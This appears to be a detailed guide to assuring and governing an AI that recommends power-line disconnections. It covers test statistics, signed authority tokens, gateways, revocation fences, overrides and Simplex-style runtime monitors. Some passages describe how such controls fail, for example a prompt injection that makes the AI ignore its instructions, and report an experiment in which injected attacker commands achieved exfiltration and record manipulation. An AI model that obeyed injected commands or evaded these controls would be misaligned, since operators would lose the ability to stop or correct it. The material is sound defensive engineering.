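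Fatouros and colleagues present a design but have not yet evaluated it. They plan to test the routing on prepared scenarios, with a pass mark of 0.9, where 1 means that every action went to the correct tier. For disconnections, an operator should set a stricter standard and accept no misrouting at all, which is feasible if the rule is a fixed table.

### Writing the assurance case

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the observation that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to specify which respects and conditions it covers. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual structure as a hierarchy, with one main claim at the top, smaller claims that support it, and evidence at the bottom. For feeder disconnections, the example operator's case might begin like this (all details invented):

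- Claim: when the AI recommends a disconnection, it names the wrong feeder at most once in 100 times.
- Operating conditions: winds are no stronger than in the recorded storms, staff have updated the network diagram within the past 24 hours, and at least 90% of line sensors are reporting.
- Evidence: results from replayed storms, simulation and live running, all on the software version now in use.
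- Assumptions: the next storms will resemble those in the tests, and the engineers who judged the answers were right.
- What would defeat the claim: the supplier trained the AI on the storms in the test, the judges saw the AI's answer before giving their own, or the supplier has changed the software since.

Writing it out shows that the claim covers wrong feeders but not dangerous lines that the AI fails to report. An AI that recommended only the three most obvious disconnections each winter would easily satisfy it. The operator needs a second claim about missed disconnections, with its own evidence.

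The operating conditions should be measurable during a storm. Bloomfield and Rushby call a set of such conditions an operational design domain. They note that a system restricted to one must also detect when it has left it, and that this detection needs its own assurance. Conventional software can easily monitor wind speed and the share of working sensors, but not "normal storm conditions". An operator that specified the latter would have no way to know when the claim no longer held.

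People who want a project to go ahead are badly placed to think of what would defeat it. The operator could ask an engineer from outside the project to write that part, and let that engineer hold up the release until someone has answered each objection. Some objections can become routine measurements. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians should also stay a metre away from them, so that repeated breaches of that distance warn of a problem before anyone gets hurt. For the example operator, a comparable warning would be a rise in the share of recommendations that engineers reject because the network diagram was wrong.

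*AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), a process from the American research organisation MITRE, makes the case part of a wider plan. The plan specifies who carries out and approves each test, how staff track software versions, and which changes require the operator to test again. Under the process, every requirement must also be testable, which would rule out a claim that the AI "supports safe storm response".

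### Trusting the AI or trusting a simpler system

The evidence can concern the AI itself or something simpler around it. Bloomfield and Rushby treat these as two ends of a spectrum. In what they call the trustworthiness perspective, the operator argues that careful training and testing have made the AI reliable enough. In the dependability perspective, the operator assumes that the AI may fail and relies on a guard, which checks each action as it happens and blocks any that would break a safety rule. A guard can be conventional software, which engineers know how to assure.

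Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards guards. They argue that strong assurance has always required engineers to understand why a design works, and nobody yet understands neural networks that well. They accept that many systems will need some of both approaches, because a guard often cannot perceive its surroundings without AI.

Guards work best where a simple measurement can show that an action is dangerous and a simple response can prevent the harm. For example, if a drone must stay inside a block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can detect when it is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. The example operator could similarly block any command to open a breaker outside the storm area, or to disconnect a third district while two are already off (an invented limit). The assurance case would then have less to prove about the AI, because no AI error could black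 out a whole city.

Such a guard would still allow many wrong disconnections because it could not identify which feeder had the broken line. If it took its network diagram from the same database as the AI, it would also allow any mistake caused by an error in the diagram, so it needs a separate source, such as a voltage measurement on the feeder.

A more serious problem is that a feeder has no obvious safe state. A train that fails can usually stop safely, but leaving a feeder on or switching it off can kill someone, so a guard that simply blocked doubtful commands would replace one danger with the other. This seems a decisive reason not to rely on the guard alone for disconnections. The operator still needs evidence of how well the AI chooses.

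Some outputs can be checked regardless of how the AI produced them. Bloomfield and Rushby give plans and designs as examples, as long as a trustworthy analysis tool exists for them. An engineer could run the AI's switching plan through established software to calculate whether any line would overload, but this would not establish whether the fallen line was on that feeder.

Adding a second AI to check the first may give less protection than their separate failure rates suggest. If each failed once in 10,000 cases and the failures were unrelated, both would fail together once in 100 million. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why it is unsafe to rely on that figure. In experiments with several versions of the same program, the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.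 Some inputs are hard, and if one version fails on a hard input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. For storm software, a hard input might be the data from a night when half the sensors have lost power.

### Five stages of testing

Robbins and colleagues recommend testing each component alone, then the whole system, then the system with its users, and finally the system in its operational setting. For an AI in a control room, these four stages could become five.

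Replaying past storms is inexpensive and endangers nobody, but the tester has to feed in the data in the order they arrived. Even if the AI scores perfectly, the tester cannot know what would have happened where it disagreed with the staff on duty, because the archive contains only the consequences of what the staff did. An archive of disconnections also omits the lines that staff should have disconnected but didn't. Archived data can also make the AI look better than it is, because staff often correct diagrams and fault reports after a storm. The tester therefore has to restore the data to their state on the night, including the errors.

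Simulation lets the tester create storms the operator has never faced, such as one that floods two substations at once. It can produce thousands of cases and follow the consequences of each choice, including choices no engineer made. Its results apply to the real network only as far as the simulator resembles that network.

Testing with hardware in the loop connects the software to real controllers and communication links, while a simulator stands in for the rest of the network. Testers can check whether the breaker receives the command that the engineer approved, how long the command takes to arrive, and what happens if the link drops halfway. Because the feeder data are still simulated, even a perfect result adds no evidence about whether the AI picks the right command.

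In the next stage, the AI runs on live data during real storms, but nobody in the control room sees its recommendations. This protects the public from its errors and lets the tester compare its recommendations with decisions the engineers made without seeing them. It also reveals late, missing and contradictory data that a tidied archive may not show. However, the tester has to wait for storms, and a mild winter may provide hardly any cases. When the AI and the engineer disagree, the crew that found the broken line is often the best judge of which was right. Because the engineers do not see the recommendations, this stage cannot show the operator how they would use them.

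In a limited release, some engineers use the AI in a few districts. The example operator should start with advice only, even though it plans to move to action on approval. This is the only stage that shows whether tired engineers catch the AI's mistakes in a real storm or accept all its advice. It is also the first to put customers at risk, so the operator should write down beforehand what result would end the release. A release small enough to be safe will probably involve too few disconnections for the operator to learn much about rare errors.

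### What a clean test record supports

Suppose that the AI makes no mistakes in *n* test cases. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, started from the same expression in 1993. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

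(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The table shows the results for the example operator's invented rate of 100 disconnections a year.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Equivalent years of live disconnections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 300 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300 |

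Replaying 300 disconnections without an error supports a claim that the error rate is at most 1%, or about one wrong feeder disconnected a year. An operator might reasonably want 0.1%, or about one in ten years, but demonstrating that from live disconnections would take 30 years, longer than any version of the software would stay in use.

The test is also hard to pass. An AI with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the rate the claim allows, would get through 300 cases without a mistake only 22% of the time. After a single mistake in 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and the operator would need roughly 475 cases in total, with no further mistakes, to bring it back to 1%. If the supplier fixes the fault, the count should start again from zero, on new cases rather than the same 300. The old cases are no longer a fair test once the developers have studied them, and Littlewood and Strigini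 warn that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount.

The 3/*n* rule also requires independent cases, but disconnections in the same storm share the same wind, diagram and broken sensors. If the 300 disconnections came from only six storms, and the AI tended to get either all of a storm's cases right or all of them wrong, the operator would effectively have six trials. The exact upper bound for six clean trials is 39%, which is too high to be useful. An assessor who sees "300 cases, no errors" should therefore ask how many storms they came from.

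The test cases must also be representative. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers have to draw them at random from an accurate picture of real use, and that the usual AI benchmarks do not meet this condition. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that there was no known way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. A supplier's excellent record on a foreign network is therefore a reason to try the product, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases the example operator needs from its own network.

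Finally, somebody has to judge each answer correctly. If the judges are wrong once in 100 cases and tend to make the same mistakes as the AI, no number of trials will support a claim that the AI's error rate is 0.1%.

### Why simulation becomes necessary, and where it is weak

For the most critical systems, waiting for enough real cases is infeasible. Butler and Finelli considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy until its first expected failure would take over a million years. They found that testing takes far less time for slow systems that can be run much faster than real time. At the same failure requirement, a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second.

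The example operator's AI is slow in this sense, since it recommends a disconnection only about twice a week. A computer could simulate 3,000 of these recommendations quickly, but Butler and Finelli caution that judging the answers often takes much longer than running the tests. If an engineer needed ten minutes to judge each answer (an invented figure), 3,000 would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work, which is expensive but feasible.

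In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and agreed that cheap computing had made very large numbers of simulated tests feasible. They wrote that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulated environment and the method of judging answers are trustworthy.

Suppose that 1% of real disconnections happen in circumstances that the simulator leaves out, such as a mobile-network failure that delays reports from the field. The AI could pass 3,000 simulated cases, or 3 million, and still fail every time in those circumstances, so the operator could claim a failure rate of no better than about 1%. To claim a rate near 0.1%, the operator would have to show that the simulator omits less than 0.1% of what really happens. Using observation alone, that would take about 3,000 real disconnections that the simulator reproduced correctly,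 which is again 30 years' worth.

Better knowledge of the system can reduce the amount of testing needed. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that, for an observer who knew nothing about a program in advance, a period without failure gives only a 50% chance that the program will run without failure for as long again. By the same formula, 300 correct disconnections would give the example operator a 75% chance of a year without disconnecting the wrong feeder. Bloomfield and Rushby show that if engineers have examined the design and are already 95% confident that it contains no faults, a period without failure supports a prediction about ten times as long. That initial confidence comes from understanding the design, so this reduction in testing is mostly unavailable for a neural network, though it might be available for a conventional guard.

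Given these limits, engineers disagree about whether software failure rates are worth calculating, and some consider them too speculative. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research sponsored by the British Ministry of Defence, accepts that the methods will not suit every piece of software but argues that, without them, organisations may miss chances to reduce risk. IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related control systems, recommends this kind of testing while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea, which others have attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to all software. The level of reliability an operator can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

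The example operator can probably support a claim of 1% with replay and live running, if it has cases from enough separate storms. Adding an engineer who catches nine out of ten of the AI's errors would bring the figure to 0.1% only if the engineer's lapses were unrelated to the AI's, and a confusing storm is likely to mislead both. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a less strict requirement may be acceptable early in a system's life, as long as people recognise it as a social and political decision about risk. The operator would then have to tell its regulator that it can rule out more than about one wrong recommendation a year but cannot rule out one, and ask whether that is good enough.

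## Granting, limiting and withdrawing the system's authority

Even when an AI has tested well, somebody at the operator has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, set limits on what the AI may do, and withdraw its authority if the evidence no longer holds. Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, an opinion piece about American federal agencies, argues that organisations spend too much time on whether a tool is safe enough and too little on who has the power to stop it. It is hard to settle who has that power once something has gone wrong.

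### Who may authorise, narrow or suspend the AI

Different people can hold these powers. Suspending the AI without good reason gives staff more to do by hand, but authorising it without good reason may lead to a death, so it makes sense to let many people suspend the AI and very few authorise it. The example operator might assign the powers like this (all details are invented).

| Power | Usual holder | At night | If calls do not get through |
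|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise the AI or widen its powers | Head of network operations | Nobody, except by emergency grant | Nobody, except by emergency grant |
| Narrow its powers | Shift manager | Senior engineer on shift | Senior engineer on shift |
| Suspend it | Any control-room engineer | Any control-room engineer | Also an engineer at a substation, for that site only |
| Restore it after a suspension | Head of network operations | On-call manager | Nobody, so it stays suspended |

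The table lists posts, so the roster for each shift has to list who holds each one. Deputies need their own credentials, because if the on-call manager has to borrow the head of operations' password, the log will record the wrong name.

The supplier's contract has to allow all this. Nextgov lists the terms that a weak contract may omit, including access to logs, notice of changes and the right to intervene. An operator whose AI runs on the supplier's computers should be able to cut it off without first opening a support ticket.

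To test who can suspend the AI, an assessor can simply phone the control room on a Sunday night and ask whoever answers how to do it. If that engineer would first have to call someone else for permission, the operator has not really given them the authority.

However, a roster does not prevent software from acting. A Modern War Institute commentary on military AI describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a system exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene. Written instructions to the AI do not close that gap, because an attacker who controls what the AI reads may be able to make it ignore them. The commentary recommends enforcing permission outside the model, at the point of action, and an authority token is one way to do that.

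### What an authority token contains

An authority token is a signed, expiring digital credential that states which actions a system may take, for whom and within what limits. The term has no standard meaning. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "delegation token". *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) divides these functions between an "authorization envelope" and an "approval token". *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a token that records who delegated what but does not block any action. A buyer told that a product "uses authority tokens" should therefore ask what the tokens contain and what happens when the system attempts an action they don't permit.

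For storm response, the example operator's token might contain the following (all values invented).

| Field | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who granted the authority | Head of network operations, through the operator's signing service |
| System identity | Which AI, in which version | Storm-response software, version 4.2 |
| Permitted actions and equipment | What the AI may do, and to what | Prepare "open breaker" commands for 60 listed feeders |
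| Limits | Conditions on those actions | At most two districts off at once, and an engineer's approval for each command |
| Expiry | When the authority ends | One hour after issue |
| Delegation | Whether the AI may pass authority to other software | No |
| Signature | Proof of origin, and that nobody has altered the token | A code made with the issuer's private key |

The token includes the system's version, so the authority applies only to the version covered by the test evidence. If the supplier installs version 4.3 overnight, the token no longer matches, and the AI cannot prepare commands until somebody authorises the new version.

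The delegation field matters if the AI is an agent that hands tasks to other agents. Under Muruaga's rule, authority can shrink but not grow as it passes along the chain. The receiving agent gets only the actions and equipment that both its own role and the sender's token allow, and it is bound by every prohibition in either. An agent with authority over 60 feeders could pass on authority over ten of them, but could not add a sixty-first.

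Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the signature, and changing a single digit of the token makes the check fail. But the signature shows only that somebody used the issuer's private key. A thief who steals that key from an ordinary configuration file can sign valid tokens, so Dalugoda requires issuers to keep it in a secrets manager or secure hardware.

Limits can also disappear when software turns a decision into a credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one named person. The system issues a credential that merely permits sending mail, so the mail service, though it checks the credential correctly, will deliver the summary to anyone. Similarly, the head of operations might approve 60 feeders and two districts, and the software might turn this into a general permission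 to open breakers. Zhou and Zhang's test is that the controls must allow only effects that the approved policy allows. The example operator can check this by trying to disconnect a sixty-first feeder on a simulator.

A limit can also fail when several systems each apply it separately. If two copies of the AI are each limited to cutting off two districts, together they can cut off four. Zhou and Zhang propose keeping a shared count and making the check and the reservation a single indivisible step, so that two copies cannot both take the last place.

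### One request from issue to action

Suppose the example operator's AI concludes at 02:10 that a fallen line is on feeder 27 (all details invented). With action on approval, the request would go through these steps:

1. At the start of the storm season, the head of network operations approves the grant. While that approval stands, the signing service issues the AI a new token every hour. To suspend the AI, an engineer tells the service to stop and the gateway to reject the current token.
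2. At 02:10, the AI sends its proposed command and its token to a gateway, which is conventional software between the AI and the breakers. Only the gateway holds the credential that opens a breaker.
3. The gateway checks the signature, expiry, software version, feeder and number of districts already off.
4. An engineer compares the proposal with the field report and the voltage reading, and approves it at 02:14.
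5. Immediately before sending the command, the gateway checks that it is the one the engineer approved, that the grant still stands, and that the facts behind the approval have not changed.
6. The gateway stores the record, sends the command, marks the approval as used and reads the breaker's position.

If a check fails or the gateway cannot complete it, the usual advice is to refuse the action. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu want this default to hold even during network outages. Muruaga's design also refuses to act if it cannot reach the record store. The Modern War Institute recommends that a system wait for a fixed period before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives.

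If the AI is refused permission to open the breaker, the fallen line stays live, so the refusal should apply only to the AI. An engineer must still be able to open the breaker through the ordinary switching system, with a login that does not depend on the token service. If engineers and the AI relied on the same service, one failed server could stop both.

### Standing grants and single-use approvals

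The hourly token is a standing grant, which covers many actions of a given kind. The engineer's approval at 02:14 covers only one action, and the gateway can enforce that limit with a hash, a short code of fixed length computed from a text. Even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. Muruaga's approval token contains a hash of the action, its target and its parameters. If a fault or an attacker changes feeder 27 to feeder 72 after the approval, the command's hash no longer matches the one in the token, and the gateway blocks the command.

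The approval also expires, works only in the session the approver gave it for, and has a counter that falls to zero after use. Muruaga tried to reuse approvals with different parameters, after expiry, after use and in another session. The software blocked every attempt.

The engineer's screen should display exactly the data that go into the hash. If it displayed feeder 27 while the software computed the hash for feeder 72, the hash would still match, and the gateway would send the wrong command with a valid approval.

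South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who are asked for approval too often grant it without a proper review. The example operator could therefore reserve single-use approvals for its 100 disconnections a year (an invented figure) and use standing grants for less dangerous work.

Muruaga uses a score to decide which actions need approval. The score is a weighted sum of how irreversible the action is, how much it affects and how sensitive the data are. This suits office software better than a control room. With equal weights, an action rated 1 for irreversibility, 0.5 for reach and 0 for data sensitivity would score 0.5. If the threshold were 0.6, this irreversible action would go ahead without approval because it involved no confidential data. A fixed rule that every disconnection needs approval avoids this.

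### Three designs and the evidence for them

South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "log in with" buttons and app permissions. One token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third delegates authority from the user to the agent. The user signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two and should specify an expiry time or an address where a service can check for revocation. South and colleagues recommend precise, machine-readable permissions for each resource, since terms such as "sensitive data" are too ambiguous to enforce. A language model may draft these permissions from plain-language instructions, but a person should review them.

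An operator that already uses these login standards could adopt this design with relatively little new software. However, OpenID Connect generally depends on a central provider to issue and validate tokens, which is a weakness if a storm cuts the connection. South and colleagues support their proposal with examples and a legal analysis, not test results.

Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) uses a token that identifies the person who gave the authority, its stated purpose and limits, and each agent that later passed the task on. A substation computer could verify the token offline with the issuer's public key, the current session number and a clock. But Dalugoda says HDP provides "the record, not the enforcement", so separate software has to block forbidden actions. The first version also signs every entry with the issuer's key, so an entry shows that the issuer recorded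 a hand-over, but not which agent made it. Dalugoda bases the case for HDP's security on the strength of its signatures and states that checking a chain of ten hand-overs takes under two milliseconds, but reports no experiment.

*Bounded Agents* is the only one of the three with substantial tests, which cover 3,154 partly overlapping cases. Its software checks each action against the token and the agent's earlier actions, and refuses the action if data are missing. For example, an agent might be allowed to read confidential files and to send email, but not to do both in one session. The example operator could use a similar rule to stop an AI that has just edited the network diagram from recommending a disconnection based on that edit.

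In one experiment, Muruaga assumed an attacker already controlled the model and inserted the attacker's command after the agent's first legitimate step. Attempts to send out data or money succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the checks, depending on the setting, and in none with them. The checks also reduced the success rate of attempts to delete things from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attempts to manipulate records or bookings from 90.5% to 12.1%.

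The software was much less effective at blocking harm that takes only one permitted action. In a separate benchmark, it blocked all 544 attempts at data theft but let through 60.4% of 510 attempts at direct harm. Disconnecting the wrong feeder is direct harm. The protection against theft also depended on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of theft attempts succeeded.

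The checks also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approval and 13.9 without it. They added negligible delay, with 99% taking under a quarter of a millisecond on an idle laptop, though this excludes network delays. All the benchmarks were synthetic and most of the tasks resembled office work, so the results are decent evidence that the mechanism works as designed but little evidence of how it would perform in control rooms.

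### Approvals that go stale

An approval that was correct when given can become wrong before it is carried out. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval is genuine and unexpired, but nobody should act on it because the loss now exceeds the agent's limit.

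Their solution separates the approval, a recorded decision, from the allowance, the current permission to act on it. The software stores every fact and rule the approval relied on. If one of them changes, the allowance lapses, and the software decides again whether to proceed, ask for more evidence or refer the case to a person. It checks once more immediately before the action and accepts no new information between the check and the action. A lapsed allowance stays lapsed even if the estimate returns to $4,800, because the log still contains the change.

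For feeder 27, the relevant facts might be where the fallen line is, how the network is currently connected, how many districts are already off, and whether anyone on the feeder depends on medical equipment. If a crew reports at 02:15 that the line belongs to feeder 31, the approval for feeder 27 should lapse at once.

Choosing which facts should cancel an approval when they change is the difficult part. Bhadane and colleagues compared their selective design with a cruder one in which any change to the case cancelled the approval. In five cases full of irrelevant events, the cruder design made 74 fresh decisions and cancelled five approvals unnecessarily, while the selective design did neither. Storm data change every few seconds, so hardly any approval would last long enough to use under the cruder design. But if the list of facts is too short, the software will keep an approval that it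 should have cancelled. It also cannot react to information from a crew's phone call until someone enters it.

In a test of 42 scripted cases, the design identified all 15 approvals that had become invalid. It stopped 14 of the actions in time and dealt with the other by compensation after the effect had occurred. A simpler system that never rechecked approvals caught none of the 15. This comparison favours the design, because the authors wrote the cases and deliberately chose a baseline that could not recheck. They acknowledge that an ordinary check of the current rules just before the action could catch many of the same changes.

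Of 43 proposed actions, the number referred to a person rose from 5 to 14. Those figures will not carry over to a real control room, but referrals will probably rise there too. Because facts change fastest when engineers are busiest, the example operator should count the extra approvals in a storm exercise before relying on the design.

### Withdrawing authority while work is under way

Suppose an engineer suspends the AI at 02:15, just after the gateway has sent the command for feeder 27. The AI stops, and the screen confirms the suspension. But the link to the substation is slow, and the command is still in a queue. At 02:40 the link recovers, the command reaches the substation, and the district loses power.

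*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why a command can still be on its way when the usual signs suggest that a stop has succeeded. A cancellation receipt shows only that a system accepted the request, and a closed program shows only that one program has ended. Revoking a token stops new uses of that token but may not stop work that another system has already accepted.

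They propose combining two measures. The operator first retires the grant, so that nobody can issue new authority under it, and then puts a "fence" at each point of action to reject anything that still relies on the retired grant. In their tests, a task that was already scheduled when the cancellation arrived still took effect in both cases with cancellation alone, and in the one case where the software retired the grant without a fence. With both measures, the software rejected the late action in both cases, and also in separate tests with a restart and an out-of-date process.

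All 17 cases gave the expected results, but they ran on one local system with simulated actions, so they illustrate the logic rather than performance on real equipment. Many older substation controllers probably cannot check a token. The example operator would then have to put the fence at its gateway and assume it could not recall any command that had already passed through.

Emptying the whole queue would be simpler but could be dangerous, because it could cancel an engineer's separate order to disconnect feeder 31 to protect a repair crew. Zhu and Wang's method keeps such an order if it has its own valid authority, but the system must record that authority explicitly so that the AI's old commands cannot be carried out under it.

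Under their method, the result can be that the old authority has ended, that it has not, or that the evidence is insufficient to tell. A missing reply never counts as confirmation that the authority has ended, however long the operator waits. The control room screen should therefore show "AI suspended" only once every site has confirmed the suspension, and until then it should list the sites that have not.

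Retries need similar care. Sending "open breaker" twice is harmless if the breaker is still open, but if an engineer has closed it in the meantime, a delayed second command cuts off the district again. Zhou and Zhang recommend using one identifier for every attempt at an operation, so that the receiving system can detect repeats.

Bucci and Lu point out that some overlap between revocation and action is unavoidable, and that organisations should decide beforehand whether actions already in progress may finish. Even a perfect revocation does not close a breaker that has already opened, so the override and the fallback are needed to bring equipment to a safe condition.

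### How long a token should last

Expiry is the only way to withdraw the AI's authority that works without a connection. Suppose software at a substation can act on a token it already holds, and the link to the control room fails just after the token arrives. If an engineer then suspends the AI, the substation won't receive the message, and with a 4-hour token the site could remain exposed to the suspended AI for 4 hours.

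With a 10-minute token, the exposure would last at most 10 minutes, but the software would need 24 renewals in 4 hours. If each renewal failed independently 0.5% of the time (an invented rate), the probability of losing authority at least once would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁴ ≈ 11%.

| Token life | Longest exposure after the link fails | Renewals in 4 hours | Chance of losing authority at least once |
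|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 24 | 11% |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 8 | 3.9% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 4 | 2.0% |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 1 | 0.5% |

The software can improve these odds by requesting a new 10-minute token every 5 minutes. It then loses authority only if two requests in a row fail, and the chance of that happening over 4 hours falls to about 0.1%, again assuming that failures are independent. Early renewal doesn't help if a storm brings down a mast and blocks every request for an hour.

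How long an authorisation should last therefore depends on how long links usually stay down and on what the AI could do in the meantime. HDP tokens last 24 hours by default, although Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes where security matters more. HDP also has no revocation list, and a day seems far too long for anything that can switch equipment.

For the example operator, a one-hour standing token is probably reasonable because it only lets the AI prepare disconnections, and an engineer must still approve each one. That approval should expire at the decision's 10-minute limit. If the AI could open breakers without approval, the operator should prefer 10-minute tokens and accept that the AI will sometimes lose its authority. In both cases, each site needs a reliable clock, because a clock that is an hour slow keeps every token valid for an extra hour.

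### Emergency grants

The AI's normal limits can be too strict for an emergency. For example, four districts may have live lines on the ground when the AI's token allows only two districts to be off at once. Engineers should disconnect the other two by hand if they have time. If they do not, the operator needs a quick way to widen the AI's authority temporarily.

There is little research on how to design such a grant. Bhadane and colleagues mention emergency access only to require a log of it, and Bucci and Lu ask for explicit review and accountability whenever authority expands. The example operator could adopt these rules (all details invented):

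- The on-call manager and the shift manager must both agree. If they cannot reach each other, the senior engineer on shift may take the place of one of them.
- They choose from a few grants that the operator has written and tested in advance, such as "four districts instead of two".
- The grant expires after one hour. It never renews automatically, and an extension needs a new decision from two people.
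- Every disconnection still needs its own approval, and the checks for changed facts stay on.
- No emergency grant may cover decisions that the operator has closed to AI, such as reconnecting a feeder after repairs.
- Somebody who took no part in the decision reviews it within five working days.

HDP is suitable for recording this. A second person can issue a new token that refers to the first person's, so both signatures remain visible. A token with wider limits can also refer to the one it replaces.

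Reviewers should check whether the emergency was real, whether the AI used the extra authority and whether it stayed within its limits. They should also count earlier grants. If the operator needed the same extra authority in five out of six storms, the standing limit is probably wrong, and the head of network operations should change it openly, with new test evidence.

### What a valid token leaves open

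An AI can hold a genuine, current and correctly limited token and still pick the wrong feeder. Muruaga's design explicitly does not address whether a permitted action is the right one. Bhadane and colleagues describe software that misreads the amount of a loss, so the controller reaches the same wrong decision on every replay. An outdated network diagram could mislead the example operator's AI in the same way, and its action would still pass every check in the gateway.

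If the operator stores the token with the decision record, an investigator can see who gave the AI its authority and whether the AI stayed within its limits. To find out whether feeder 27 was the right choice, the investigator still needs the crew's report of where the line came down.

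## Building the override and the fallback

An engineer who stops the AI during a storm still has to bring the network to a safe state, which is a condition the equipment or service can acceptably stay in while people regain control. The remaining storm work then depends on the fallback.

### Five kinds of override

"Override" can mean anything from refusing one recommendation to switching off a server. The table shows how five kinds of override might work for the example operator (all details are invented).

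| Override | Who or what triggers it | What state follows | How normal working resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one recommendation | An engineer who disagrees with it | The feeder stays on and the AI keeps working | At once, though the AI may not repeat the recommendation unless its data change |
| Change a recommendation | An engineer who thinks the fallen line is on feeder 31 instead of 27 | Feeder 31 goes off, on the engineer's authority | Once the AI's network data include the change |
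| Pause one function | An engineer, or software that finds fewer than 90% of line sensors reporting | The AI recommends no disconnections but still orders visits to minor faults | A manager restores the function after staff have found the cause |
| Take manual control | An engineer who doubts the AI's data about the network | Engineers do all the switching, and the AI can only display advice | Staff check the AI's data against the real breaker positions, then return one function at a time |
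| Shut the system down | Any control-room engineer, or security staff who suspect an intrusion | There is no AI output, but relays and the ordinary switching system still work | Engineers restart a known version and run it unseen on live data before restoring its authority |

If a line really is down, rejecting a disconnection leaves it live, even though rejection can look like the cautious choice. The screen should therefore prompt the engineer to enter the alternative, such as sending a crew or disconnecting a different feeder. A changed recommendation is a new command, so it should go through the gateway's checks again. Otherwise, an engineer who typed 13 instead of 31 could cut off a district unrelated to the fault.

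Some products may have only a main off switch. Staff who used it to stop bad disconnections would also lose the list of minor faults, so they might put up with the bad recommendations for too long. An assessor can ask the operator to demonstrate each of the five on a simulator.

### When "off" is dangerous

Switching off the storm-response software is fairly safe for the equipment, because the network runs without it. Switching off an AI that balances a live process is riskier. Suppose the example operator had a second AI that set the charging rate of household batteries on one transformer every two seconds (this AI and all its numbers are invented). If somebody switched it off at 6 p.m., the batteries might keep charging at the last rate they received while people started cooking, and overload the transformer. If all the batteries stopped charging at once, the load would drop suddenly and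 the voltage might rise too far. The batteries need a preset response for when the AI stops sending instructions, such as slowing to a low, fixed rate.

Some machines must keep moving to stay in a safe state. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain that a car can stop somewhere safe but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot, so its designers may have it circle instead. A spacecraft may have a set of safe orbits. These states also have a time limit, since an aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low.

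An operator can test a proposed safe state with four questions:

- Can the equipment reach it from any condition it is likely to be in, using only the controls that would still work?
- How long can it stay there?
- Does it depend on anything that could fail along with the AI, such as a mobile network or a shared server?
- Who might come to harm in the meantime?

The last of these rules out a single safe state for feeders, so the example operator could write a rule that depends on the evidence. Staff might switch off any feeder with a credible report of a line on the ground, and leave every other feeder on, with its protective relays working, until a crew has inspected it. They would also need a list of homes with medical equipment on each feeder, so that they could send help as soon as the power went off. The rule will sometimes be wrong, but engineers can discuss it before a storm rather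 than having to invent it during one.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

No person could supervise the battery AI command by command, since it issues one every two seconds. Runtime assurance lets a simple, well-checked system take over from a complex one before it does harm. The best-known design is called Simplex. For the batteries, it would work as follows:

1. Engineers set a limit. The transformer must never carry more than 1,000 kilowatts (kW).
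2. They build a backup controller that can only slow the charging to the low, fixed rate. It is simple enough for them to verify thoroughly.
3. They calculate the conditions from which the backup can still keep the load below the limit. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, calls this set of conditions the recovery region.
4. Every two seconds, the AI proposes a charging rate. A monitor, which is also simple software, calculates how high the load could be by the next check if the proposal went through.
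5. If the load would still be inside the recovery region, the monitor passes the proposal on. If not, the backup takes over.
6. The backup stays in control until the load meets a condition for returning to the AI.

The backup has to keep the system safe, but it does not have to do the AI's job as well as the AI does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. Under the backup, households would charge their batteries more slowly, perhaps at a higher price, but the transformer would survive.

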